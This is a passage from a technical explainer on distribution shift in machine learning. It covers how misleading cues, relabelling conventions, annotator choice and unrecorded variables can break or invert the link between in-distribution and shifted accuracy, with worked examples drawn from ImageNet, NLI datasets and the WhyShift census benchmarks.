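CLIP came closest to people on every treatment in the table. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from images paired with text favours the meaning of a picture over its surface details. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) supports this with an experiment on small pictures with conflicting cues. Standard image networks mostly relied on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. The objections to conflict tests may apply to this result too.

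Training data is another possible explanation, at least for sketches and renditions. The filtering experiments showed that CLIP's advantage on stylised pictures depends partly on having seen similar pictures in training. A sketch lacks natural texture, but it may still be a familiar kind of input for a model trained on images from all over the web. CLIP dates from 2021, and its scores do not show how 2026 assistants, which answer free-form questions about images, would perform on these tests.

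## What happens when a misleading cue reverses?

A reversed cue leads a model that relied on it to the wrong answer, whereas a missing cue just removes information the model used. Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shows the effect of a reversal. Models decide whether a digit is less than 5, so its shape is the core feature. Its colour is spurious, because researchers colour each digit to match its label with a chosen probability.

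*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses three sets of these pictures. Colour usually indicates the right label in two of them, called +90% and +80%, and the wrong label in the third, called −90%. Standard training methods kept high accuracy on the first two sets but did poorly on the third.

Suppose colour gives the right label for 85% of the training pictures and shape for 75%. After the reversal, colour is right for only 10%. The table shows three models that each follow colour on a share of randomly chosen pictures and shape on the rest.

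| Share of pictures in which the model follows colour | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 10% |

Shifted accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each extra point of ID accuracy. Ordinary training favours the last model because colour is the more reliable cue in the training pictures.

More varied training data can weaken this preference. When the same work added a fourth set whose colours were also mostly reversed (−80%), models' worst accuracy across the sets came much closer to their median accuracy. Adding a set with the usual colours left a large gap between the two.

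### When a shift exposes reliance on a cue

A misleading cue can do harm without reversing completely. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) asked when a shifted test set is a good test of whether models use the right features. Their condition is that non-causal correlations with the label are "reversed or have sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio" in the shifted data. In their 2025 audit of benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues derived more general conditions that are necessary and sufficient. Accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

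One way to write the requirement is to compare two classifiers. Let $f$ be the classifier with the highest ID accuracy, and $f_{\text{core}}$ the best classifier that uses only core features. The shift exposes reliance on the cue if

$$\text{shifted accuracy}(f_{\text{core}}) > \text{shifted accuracy}(f)$$

The earlier two-feature model shows how much the cue has to weaken. Let $c$ and $s$ be the signal-to-noise ratios of the core and spurious features in training, and let $m$ be the share of the spurious signal that remains after the shift. Removal means $m = 0$ and full reversal means $m = -1$. If the noise stays the same, the inequality holds exactly when

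$$m < \frac{c}{c + \sqrt{c^2 + s^2}}$$

With $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.36. If the cue keeps half its strength, the classifier that uses it scores 88% on the shifted data and the core-only classifier scores 84%, so using the cue still helps. A reversal makes $m$ negative, which is always below the threshold, so the core-only classifier does better. Extra noise in the spurious feature can have the same effect even if the signal stays intact, but here the noise would have to slightly more than double.

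The line disappears only if the models differ in how much they use the cue. Models with the same mix of core and spurious weights can stay on a rising line even after a full reversal. A rising line among similar models is therefore weak evidence that a test set contains no harmful reversal.

### How the choice of models hides an inverted trend

Wenzel and colleagues found no falling trend in 172 dataset pairs. Teney and colleagues argue that such studies missed falling trends because the models they compared were too similar. Even the 1,000 classifiers in Teney and colleagues' own experiment with the Camelyon17 tumour slides covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy.

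To widen the range, they trained another 24,000 classifiers on the same extracted features, in groups of 24, with a penalty when classifiers in a group responded to the same features. Among these classifiers, shifted accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, so the best classifiers for the new hospital did not have the highest ID accuracy.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. One was Waterbirds, where they measured shifted accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy. Another consisted of abstracts of scientific preprints to be sorted into 172 subjects, with test abstracts from a different period, and nobody had built a reversed cue into it. In published results, they found the same pattern on three tests of whether one sentence follows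 from another, a task known for misleading cues.

On these further datasets, each point in their plots is a model at one stage of training, so part of the trend comes from comparing earlier and later versions of the same model. This is strong evidence that ID accuracy can be a bad guide to when to stop training, but weaker evidence about choosing between finished models, which most studies of the line compare.

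### Wrong labels can invert the trend without a reversal

Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks on Colored MNIST until they made no errors on the training set, which included some deliberately wrong labels. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. Shifted accuracy rose with ID accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

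Colour still predicted the correct label in this test, but less reliably. As in the satellite experiment, the spurious cue did not invert the trend without wrong labels. Further experiments suggested that the cue was also necessary for the inversion on these datasets.

Their theorem puts a bound on the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant features. Suppose a classifier uses $k$ such features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the shift moves these features against their weights by $\gamma$ on average. Let $\sigma$ describe the random variation in each feature's shift and $C$ be the largest score of any example the classifier assigns to the positive class. If $C$ is at most $k\tau\gamma$, the probability that the shift overturns a positive answer is at least

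$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\left(\tau\gamma - C/k\right)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

In the earlier example of 100 irrelevant features with weights of 0.05 and a harmful shift of 0.5, this probability is at least 86% if $C = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 1$. With 200 features and the other values unchanged, it is above 99.99%.

The theorem is about a single classifier's errors after a shift. For shifted accuracy to fall as ID accuracy rises, classifiers with higher ID accuracy must also use more irrelevant features or give them more weight. In the simulations with noisy labels, classifiers trained on more data did use more irrelevant features.

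### Curved trends between groups

A cue can also produce a curve instead of a straight falling line. In Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance between data subpopulations*, one example is a set of pictures in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Pictures that fit this pattern form the majority group, and indoor dogs and outdoor cats form the minority. The majority made up 90% of the ID data but only half of the shifted data, so

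$$\text{ID} = 0.9 \times \text{majority accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{minority accuracy}$$

$$\text{shifted} = 0.5 \times \text{majority accuracy} + 0.5 \times \text{minority accuracy}$$

If each point of accuracy gained on the majority comes with a loss of more than one but less than nine points on the minority, ID accuracy rises while shifted accuracy falls. Three hypothetical models show how this can bend the trend between ID and shifted accuracy.

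| Model | Majority | Minority | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| B | 75% | 30% | 70.5% | 52.5% |
| C | 95% | 65% | 92% | 80% |

Model B relies more on the setting than A does, which raises its accuracy on indoor cats but lowers it on outdoor ones. Model C recognises the animals better, so it is more accurate on both groups. A line through A and C would predict 63.7% for B, about 11 points too high.

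Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets and found that minority accuracy followed majority accuracy along an upward-bending curve, which they call a "moon shape". In some ranges, minority accuracy fell steadily as majority accuracy rose. The curve was much more pronounced on the three datasets with a spurious cue than on the three where the minority group was merely rare. When they strengthened the cue in a controlled experiment, the curve bent more.

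The models were close to these curves, so ID accuracy still gave a lot of information about shifted accuracy, but the relationship was not linear. Methods that estimate shifted accuracy from how often models agree with one another systematically overestimated it when there was a spurious cue.

The curve bends the other way on Camelyon17, where the varied classifiers of Teney and colleagues reached their highest OOD accuracy at an intermediate ID accuracy. We therefore can't assume that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises only among weak models or only among strong ones.

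### When the source of a text becomes the cue

Text can carry traces of where it came from, such as an acronym used at only one hospital. If a condition is more common in that hospital's training notes, a model can use the acronym to predict it. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* studies what happens when the link between source and label changes, which it calls provenance shift. For example, a hospital may have supplied training notes mainly from patients at high risk of drug abuse, then start sending notes from all its patients.

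The toolkit measures the link between source $z$ and label $y$ by

$$\log_{10}\alpha = \log_{10}\frac{P(y=1 \mid z=1)}{P(y=1 \mid z=0)}$$

In the experiments, this value was −0.6 in training, so 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had the label 1. At +0.6, these percentages were swapped. The classes and the sources stayed equally common throughout, so the main change was which source went with which label.

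After this exact reversal, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 83% for detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, 51% for hate speech and 37% for predicting deaths from hospital notes. Discarding training examples until source and label were unrelated raised the average over the three tasks from 57% to 65%. No other method tested did better, and many were more complex. The improvement supports the view that the link between source and label caused part of the lost accuracy.

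The strength of the link ranged from −1 to +1 across the test sets and explained most of the variation in shifted worst-group accuracy, with R-squared values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three tasks. In-distribution worst-group accuracy did not reliably predict shifted worst-group accuracy across the five training runs.

These two comparisons answer different questions. The first uses the same models on many test sets, so it shows how much a given reversal will hurt, but not which model to choose. The test sets also covered a wide range of shifts by design, while the five runs differed only in random seed. Calculating $\alpha$ for a new setting requires labels from that setting, or at least a good estimate of how common the outcome is in each source.

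### Are harmful reversals rare, or do benchmarks leave them out?

The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues covered image datasets from the widely used DomainBed and WILDS collections and a text dataset of 2 million online comments, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). In most of the datasets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have higher shifted accuracy too. In the audit, a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data. Such a benchmark can't distinguish models that ignore misleading cues from models that rely on them.

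This result may mean that harmful reversals are rare in practice. The best evidence for this reading comes from tabular data about people. Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that models using all available features did better in new settings than models using only the presumed causes of an outcome.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of those datasets and found that many of the non-causal features kept nearly the same relation to the outcome. Some of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in an income dataset, changed much more. So the misleading-cue problem hardly arose, and leaving out features only discarded useful information.

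They also simulated data in which it did arise. The outcome was $y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$, with $x$ as the causal feature, $r$ as the other features and $s = 1$ in training. The model with all features had the lower error at $s = 1$, but the causal model, which uses only $x$, had the lower error at $s = -1$. With one extra feature, and with every coefficient and variance equal to 1, the squared errors at $s = 1$ are 1 for the model with all features and 2 for the causal model. At $s = -1$ they are 5 and 2. The two models have equal errors at $s = 0.5$, which illustrates Machlanski and colleagues' point that a small shift may not make the causal model better.

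The other reading is that harmful reversals occur but benchmarks seldom include them. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed, who are the people it is supposed to find. Strictly, the cue is removed rather than reversed, because none of these patients has a tube yet, but this can satisfy the same condition. A benchmark that took both its training and test X-rays from treated patients would not reveal the problem.

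On both readings, most current benchmarks contain few harmful reversals. The readings differ on whether benchmarks resemble the situations in which people use models, and the audit can't settle this because it examined only benchmarks. But some of those benchmarks come from practical tasks, such as classifying new satellite images, and their rising lines are evidence that whole datasets seldom invert when the source changes in an ordinary way.

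The case that inversions are rare is much weaker for smaller groups of examples. Salaudeen and colleagues, for example, found the inverted trend on most of the chest X-rays. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, so that they wouldn't mistake the difficulty of an image for the effect of a misleading cue. Such inversions don't appear in a plot of overall accuracy, so the scarcity of falling lines in published plots is weak evidence of how common they are.

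The 2025 audit recommends building better tests from natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change a cue without anyone designing the change. Counting how often such events invert the trend, including events that were not selected for being harmful, would also give the first direct estimate of how rare reversals are.

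## What happens when the labelling convention changes?

Which labels count as correct depends on who assigns them and what instructions they follow. For example, a social network might tell its moderators to stop treating insults between friends as abuse. The correct label for some comments would then change from "abusive" to "acceptable", even though the comments stay the same. This is a concept shift that comes from the annotators, not from a change in the outcome itself.

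### Random and systematic changes

Suppose a task has two classes and a random share $h$ of the labels flips, regardless of the input or any model's answer. A model with an old accuracy of $a$ is still right where it was right and the label stayed, and it becomes right where it was wrong and the label flipped:

$$\text{new accuracy} = (1 - h)\,a + h\,(1 - a) = h + (1 - 2h)\,a$$

If a fraction $h = 0.1$ of binary labels is flipped at random, models with 80% and 90% accuracy fall to 74% and 82%. The relationship between original and shifted accuracy is still linear, with a slope of 0.8, and the models keep their order. At $h = 0.5$ every model scores 50%, and the trend inverts only above that. The threshold is higher with more classes. For ten classes it is 90%, if each flipped label is equally likely to become any of the other classes.

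New rules usually change particular kinds of labels. Suppose a rule reverses every label in one region $R$ of the inputs, such as insults between friends. Accuracy in the region changes from $\text{acc}_R$ to $1 - \text{acc}_R$, so each model loses

$$P(R)\,(2\,\text{acc}_R - 1)$$

The table shows two models when the region contains 20% of the inputs.

| Model | Old accuracy | Old accuracy in $R$ | Loss | New accuracy |
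|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 18 points | 72% |
| B | 85% | 55% | 2 points | 83% |

Model A led B by 5 points because it was 8 points ahead inside the region and 3 behind outside it. Reversing the labels there turns the gain inside the region into an 8-point loss, which puts A 11 points behind. In general, two models change places if more than half of the better one's lead came from the relabelled region. A small region can therefore reorder models with similar accuracy, but rarely those that are far apart.

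### Relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet allows a direct test, because several teams have relabelled the same pictures. Its creators searched the web for pictures of each class and asked annotators whether that class was present. Each picture therefore has one label, even if it shows several objects. One picture described in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) has a groom and a gown in the foreground, but its official label is "picket fence". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that in 650 of 2,156 pictures with several objects, most annotators chose a main object that did not match the official label.

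Shankar and colleagues checked whether each prediction that 72 models made on 40,683 pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 was correct. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures. Accepting any correct label raised the models' accuracy by a median of 8.9 points. The new accuracy was almost perfectly linear in the old one, with few changes in rank.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found a weaker link between accuracy on the original labels and accuracy on new labels among the best models. They used model predictions to propose labels for the 50,000 validation pictures. For the 24,889 pictures where a model disagreed with the official label, five people judged each proposal. Each extra point of original accuracy went with 0.86 points of new accuracy among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger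 half.

Beyer and colleagues explain this by showing that models had learned ImageNet's labelling habits. For example, pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would match the official one 29.9% of the time, but one of the best networks matched it 71.1% of the time. Learning these habits raises accuracy on the old labels but doesn't help when any valid label counts as correct. Shankar and colleagues saw no such flattening, possibly because their 72 models dated from 2012 to 2018.

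*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes a real case resembling the region flip. An algorithm flagged 5,440 ImageNet pictures as probably mislabelled, and crowd workers confirmed 2,916 of them, about 6% of the test set. For 1,428 of these, most workers agreed on a different label. Correcting the errors left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged on the whole test set but almost reversed it on those 1,428 pictures. There, NASNet, a large network, fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

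Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn systematic labelling errors more thoroughly. They calculate that ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled pictures made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

The way the pictures were chosen probably exaggerates the reversal. The algorithm relied on a ResNet-50's predictions, and the workers chose between the official label and the algorithm's alternative. The corrected labels therefore came from a ResNet-50's predictions, which should help similar networks, and ResNet-50 rose to second place. Test sets filtered against one model have a related problem. But the same pattern appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10, where the algorithm used a different type of network.

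*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest full relabelling. Seven trained annotators, helped by model suggestions, marked every prominent object in each validation image. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images had several valid labels. The table gives accuracy for six of the ten models tested, calculated without the images that show no ImageNet class.

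| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised image model | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised image model | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP2 | Learns from images paired with text | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% |

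Across all ten models, the two accuracies have an R-squared of 0.99, with a slope of about 0.75. But the gains depend on the type of model. The multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points and the supervised models at most 1.2, presumably because the supervised models had already learned which label ImageNet tends to assign. These differences moved SigLIP2 from 1.3 points behind EfficientNetV2 to 0.2 points ahead.

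### How annotators' votes affected ImageNetV2

Annotators also decide which pictures enter a test set. When Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, they measured each candidate picture's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the class. They then chose pictures whose selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue that this accidentally made the new set harder, because about ten votes per picture give only a noisy measurement of selection frequency.

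Suppose 90% of annotators would accept a clear picture and 60% would accept a doubtful one. Suppose also that clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet, which annotators had already filtered, but only 30% of the new candidates. Matching the two sets by votes would still leave a smaller share of clear pictures in the new set, because among pictures that 8 of 10 annotators accept, about 86% of those from ImageNet are clear, compared with 41% of the candidates.

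Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2's average had been slightly higher in the original votes. They estimate that this difference explains 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Recht and colleagues' own data support this explanation, because matching with five votes per picture instead of ten increased the drop from 12 to 14 points.

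After the correction, the accuracies still fall on a line, but its slope drops from 1.13 to 1.01. This removes most of the evidence that models gained more on the new pictures than on the old ones. But a slope near 1 means that gains on the old pictures carried over in full, so Recht and colleagues' argument that models had not overfit to the test set still holds.

An experiment by Shankar and colleagues complicates this account. Five trained people labelled 1,000 pictures from each set, and each person's accuracy differed by less than one point between the sets. Every model still lost 5 to 8 points, even when any correct label counted. If ImageNetV2 were simply more ambiguous, people should have done worse on it too. But the findings are compatible if the new pictures are harder for models and hurried crowd workers but still clear to trained people who spend a median of 26 seconds on each.

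Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much more of the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 to single-label scoring. They report that about 48% of ImageNetV2 pictures have several valid labels, compared with 16% of ImageNet pictures. Accepting any valid label cut the drop to less than one point for 78 of 315 models, although others still lost up to 11 points.

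However, the labels for the two sets came from different relabelling projects. If the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted more labels per picture, the drop would shrink even if the pictures were equally complex. Anzaku and colleagues report that Shankar and colleagues, using smaller samples, found several valid labels for 30.0% of ImageNet pictures and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 pictures. Shankar and colleagues reviewed both sets the same way, so their estimate of a 5 to 8-point loss is more reliable.

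Volkov and colleagues' estimate of label errors has a similar weakness. When GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP2 model agreed on an answer, that answer was counted as wrong for 4.7% of ImageNet pictures and 11.2% of ImageNetV2 pictures, so the researchers infer that ImageNetV2 has more wrong labels. But they scored ImageNet with their new labels, which allow several answers, and ImageNetV2 with its original single labels. They also assume that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which is the point in dispute.

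### When annotators disagree about language

In natural language inference, annotators decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. One example pairs a picture caption about a woman wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. Most of the original annotators said the statement follows from the caption, but in a later study 93 of 100 people chose "neither".

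In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of more than 4,600 examples from three datasets. They built on work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who had collected graded judgements from 50 annotators and found that disagreements were reproducible, and so not just careless errors. From SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues took only examples on which three of the five original annotators had agreed. They relabelled the whole development set of the third dataset, αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two events better explains a story.

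The last column of the table compares the accuracies of nine language models on the old and new majority labels.

| Dataset | Examples whose majority label changed | R-squared, old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 11% | 0.99 |
| SNLI, disputed examples | 25% | 0.76 |
| MNLI, disputed examples | 32% | 0.93 |

The share of changed labels does not determine the fit. More labels changed on MNLI than on SNLI, but the models' old accuracies also covered a wider range on MNLI (55% to 67%) than on SNLI (67% to 75%). Relabelling alone raised every model's accuracy on SNLI and lowered it on MNLI. It also moved the ALBERT model from sixth place to third on SNLI. Across the full development sets, relabelling changed only about 4% of SNLI labels and 5% of MNLI labels, so it would barely affect the usual scores.

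### How the choice of annotators changes the ranking of language models

Many tests of language models have no fixed answers. Instead, people choose the better of two responses, and a model's score is its win rate. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how these scores depend on who judges. In one dataset, two crowd workers and two experts had judged each of 10,461 comparisons among six models. When the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

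The six models nevertheless ranked in the same order with either group. The flip formula would predict this if the reversals were random, with win rates about 18% closer together. But the reversals were not entirely random, since changing the group moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 points (one standard deviation). Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of changing places.

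Jha estimates that changing the group would reorder at least one pair of models with probability 0.28 in a ranking of six, 0.86 in a ranking of ten and 0.9997 in a ranking of twenty. The estimates for the larger rankings assume that models are evenly spaced over the same range of scores and that the shifts in win rate are independent. All the estimates count any change of order, which will often be a swap between models with nearly equal scores.

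Replacing people with a language model still means choosing whose judgements to follow, because models agree with some groups more than others. Jha tested three language models as judges, and each agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that in most of its comparisons on content moderation, language models' judgements were furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

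When a few annotators judge a matter of taste, the ranking of models can depend on who the annotators are. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated eight language models on emotionally expressive writing, and their rankings were almost unrelated or opposed. Leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two of three cases. The average number of emojis a model used explained 79% of the differences in average score. The scores of the seven models listed differed by at most 0.25 points, so individual tastes could easily decide the order.

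### When a lower score means a worse model

A model can lose accuracy because it learned the old convention well. If the new rule reverses 20% of the labels, the region formula implies that a model that was always right under the old rule loses 20 points, while a model that guessed on those examples loses nothing. If users need the new rule, the lower score correctly measures the model's usefulness to them. The remedy is to retrain the model on new labels, since a better model trained on the old ones would make the same mistakes.

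Researchers can separate the effect of the convention from the effect of new inputs by scoring the old and new inputs under one set of rules. Shankar and colleagues did this for ImageNetV2 with multi-label scoring. Models still lost 5 to 8 points, which can't be due to a difference in scoring rules. Researchers can also review individual mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* found that nearly half of the best models' remaining ImageNet mistakes were valid answers, while about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

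Nie and colleagues also measured how well people matched the old and new labels. On a sample of 200 disputed MNLI examples, the majority answers of 100 new annotators matched the old labels 66% of the time and the new ones 86% of the time. The best model, RoBERTa-large, scored 67% on the old labels and 64% on the new ones. It therefore seemed to have reached human level on the old labels, but it was 22 points behind people on the new ones, even though its own score was only 3 points lower.

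## What happens when unrecorded variables change the outcome?

A new labelling rule changes which answers count as correct. In a table of census, traffic or medical records, the outcome itself can differ between people with identical entries, because it also depends on things that nobody recorded. If $u$ is an unrecorded variable, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\,P(u \mid x)$$

$P(y \mid x)$ can therefore differ between two places even if $P(y \mid x, u)$ is the same in both, because the mix of $u$ among people with the same $x$ can differ.

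Suppose a table records people's jobs and education but not how well they speak English. Among managers with a degree, 70% of good English speakers have a high income, compared with 20% of the others. The overall share of these managers with a high income is then 65% in a place where 90% of them speak English well, but 35% in a place where only 30% do.

If these managers make up a fifth of the people in both places, a model that predicts a high income for them loses 6 points of overall accuracy after the move. A model that predicts a low income for them gains 6 points. In general, let $p(x)$ and $p'(x)$ be the probability of class 1 before and after the shift, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model predicts class 1 and 0 otherwise. If the mix of inputs stays the same, then

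$$\text{change in accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p'(x) - p(x))\,(2f(x) - 1)\big]$$

When an unrecorded variable changes the outcome for some inputs, two models lose different amounts of accuracy only if they give different answers for some of those inputs. The variable can lower every model's accuracy equally, which preserves the linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, or it can change the ranking of models that disagree about the affected inputs.

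### How DISDE splits a loss of accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced DISDE, a method that estimates how much of a model's loss comes from new inputs and how much from a change in $P(y \mid x)$. It has four steps:

1. Train a second classifier to tell, from the inputs alone, whether an example comes from the source data or the shifted data.
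2. Use its probabilities to build a shared input distribution, which favours inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are now the densities of the source and shifted inputs, the shared density is proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$.
3. Reweight the source examples and the shifted examples so that each set follows the shared distribution.
4. Measure the original model's accuracy on all four sets: source and shifted, each with and without the new weights.

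The table gives an invented example with two groups of people, A and B.

| Data | Share in group A | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Source, reweighted | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Shifted, reweighted | 50% | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Shifted | 20% | 85% | 60% | 65% |

Only $P(y \mid x)$ differs between the two reweighted sets, so this difference accounts for 7.5 of the 21 points lost, or 36%. The other 13.5 points come from the change in inputs.

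DISDE needs labelled examples from the shifted data, and the source and shifted inputs must overlap. If group B never appeared in the source data, nobody could measure accuracy on that group under the old $P(y \mid x)$. DISDE would then attribute the whole loss on group B to input shift, even if $P(y \mid x)$ had changed too. A large $P(y \mid x)$ term doesn't prove that a hidden variable is responsible, since new class proportions or a new labelling convention can also produce one.

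Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a case with a known cause. They left education out of a model that predicted employment in West Virginia, then used the model in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and DISDE attributed much of the loss to a change in $P(y \mid x)$. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included scored 70% in Maryland. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and used it on the general population. DISDE correctly attributed most of that loss to unfamiliar inputs.

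A network can also create a hidden variable by discarding information. Cai and colleagues used satellite images to test a training method that makes the network's internal features look alike in the source and shifted data. The method reduced the loss due to unfamiliar features but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels. Overall, it did no better than ordinary training.

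### Seven comparisons in WhyShift

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE in WhyShift, a benchmark built from five tables of census and traffic data. They tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 combinations of method and settings. The methods included logistic regression, neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

The table shows the seven comparisons that Liu and colleagues featured. The drop and the share due to $P(y \mid x)$ are for a well-tuned XGBoost model. The first R-squared column covers every configuration, and the last is calculated from the average accuracies they report for well-tuned versions of each method.

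| Prediction | Source and shifted data | Drop in points | Share due to $P(y \mid x)$ | R-squared, all configurations | R-squared, tuned methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 | 0.00 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 | 0.26 |
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 | 0.34 |
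| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 | 0.77 |
| Income | Young to old (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 | 0.97 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line fails under concept shift. The two comparisons dominated by input shift have the highest R-squared values, but the fit does not steadily worsen as the share due to $P(y \mid x)$ grows. Among the other five, Bogotá has the largest such share and the best fit across all configurations, while Oregon has the smallest share and the worst fit. Liu and colleagues chose the seven comparisons to cover a wide range of shifts, and they simulated one of the two dominated by input shift.

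They plotted raw accuracies, whereas the 2021 experiments used the probit scale. The difference probably matters little, because the probit transform is nearly linear for accuracies between about 15% and 85%.

### How badly tuned models distort the fit

Including every configuration matters more. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Puerto Rico comparison with models trained on text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces from a description of each row. Many of these models collapsed, meaning they predicted the same class for everyone. In one set of models, 62% collapsed in both places, and R-squared was higher than for the same configurations trained on the original table.

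For example, suppose 100 models average 80% accuracy in California and 71% in Puerto Rico, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 points. If the two accuracies are unrelated, R-squared is about zero. Now add 100 models that predict a low income for everyone, which is right for 58.9% of Californians and 89.4% of Puerto Ricans. R-squared rises to 0.95, and the fitted line slopes downwards.

Using only tuned methods makes the contrast in WhyShift clearer. R-squared is at most 0.34 for the five comparisons dominated by shifts in $P(y \mid x)$, and at least 0.77 for the other two. Bogotá's relatively good fit disappears. From Mississippi to Hawaii, the trend is negative, because several methods designed for robustness scored about 78.5% in Hawaii while the tree-based ones scored about 71%. Those robust methods scored so similarly that they may have predicted the same class for nearly everyone.

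Differences in the range of in-distribution accuracy don't explain this contrast, although a narrow range can also lower R-squared. Without one unusually weak method, the range in the young-to-old comparison is only 2.4 points, narrower than California's 4.2, but R-squared is still 0.81.

### The missing variable in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues guessed that the income table lacked a measure of English proficiency, since most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. Adding this measure from the original census survey reduced XGBoost's accuracy drop from 10.3 points to 2.1, but gave no significant improvement for a move from California to South Dakota.

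This is good evidence that a hidden variable caused much of the drop in accuracy in Puerto Rico. But even the improved model, at about 80%, was less accurate there than predicting a low income for everyone. So a model's accuracy in Puerto Rico depends partly on how often it predicts a low income.

They also searched for groups of people for whom the best predictions differed most between the two places. One such group was women over 30 with a degree who worked full time in fields such as management, finance or education. Adding 250 labelled examples from the group they found improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed a related method that finds subgroups with large losses and then looks for the variables that explain those losses.

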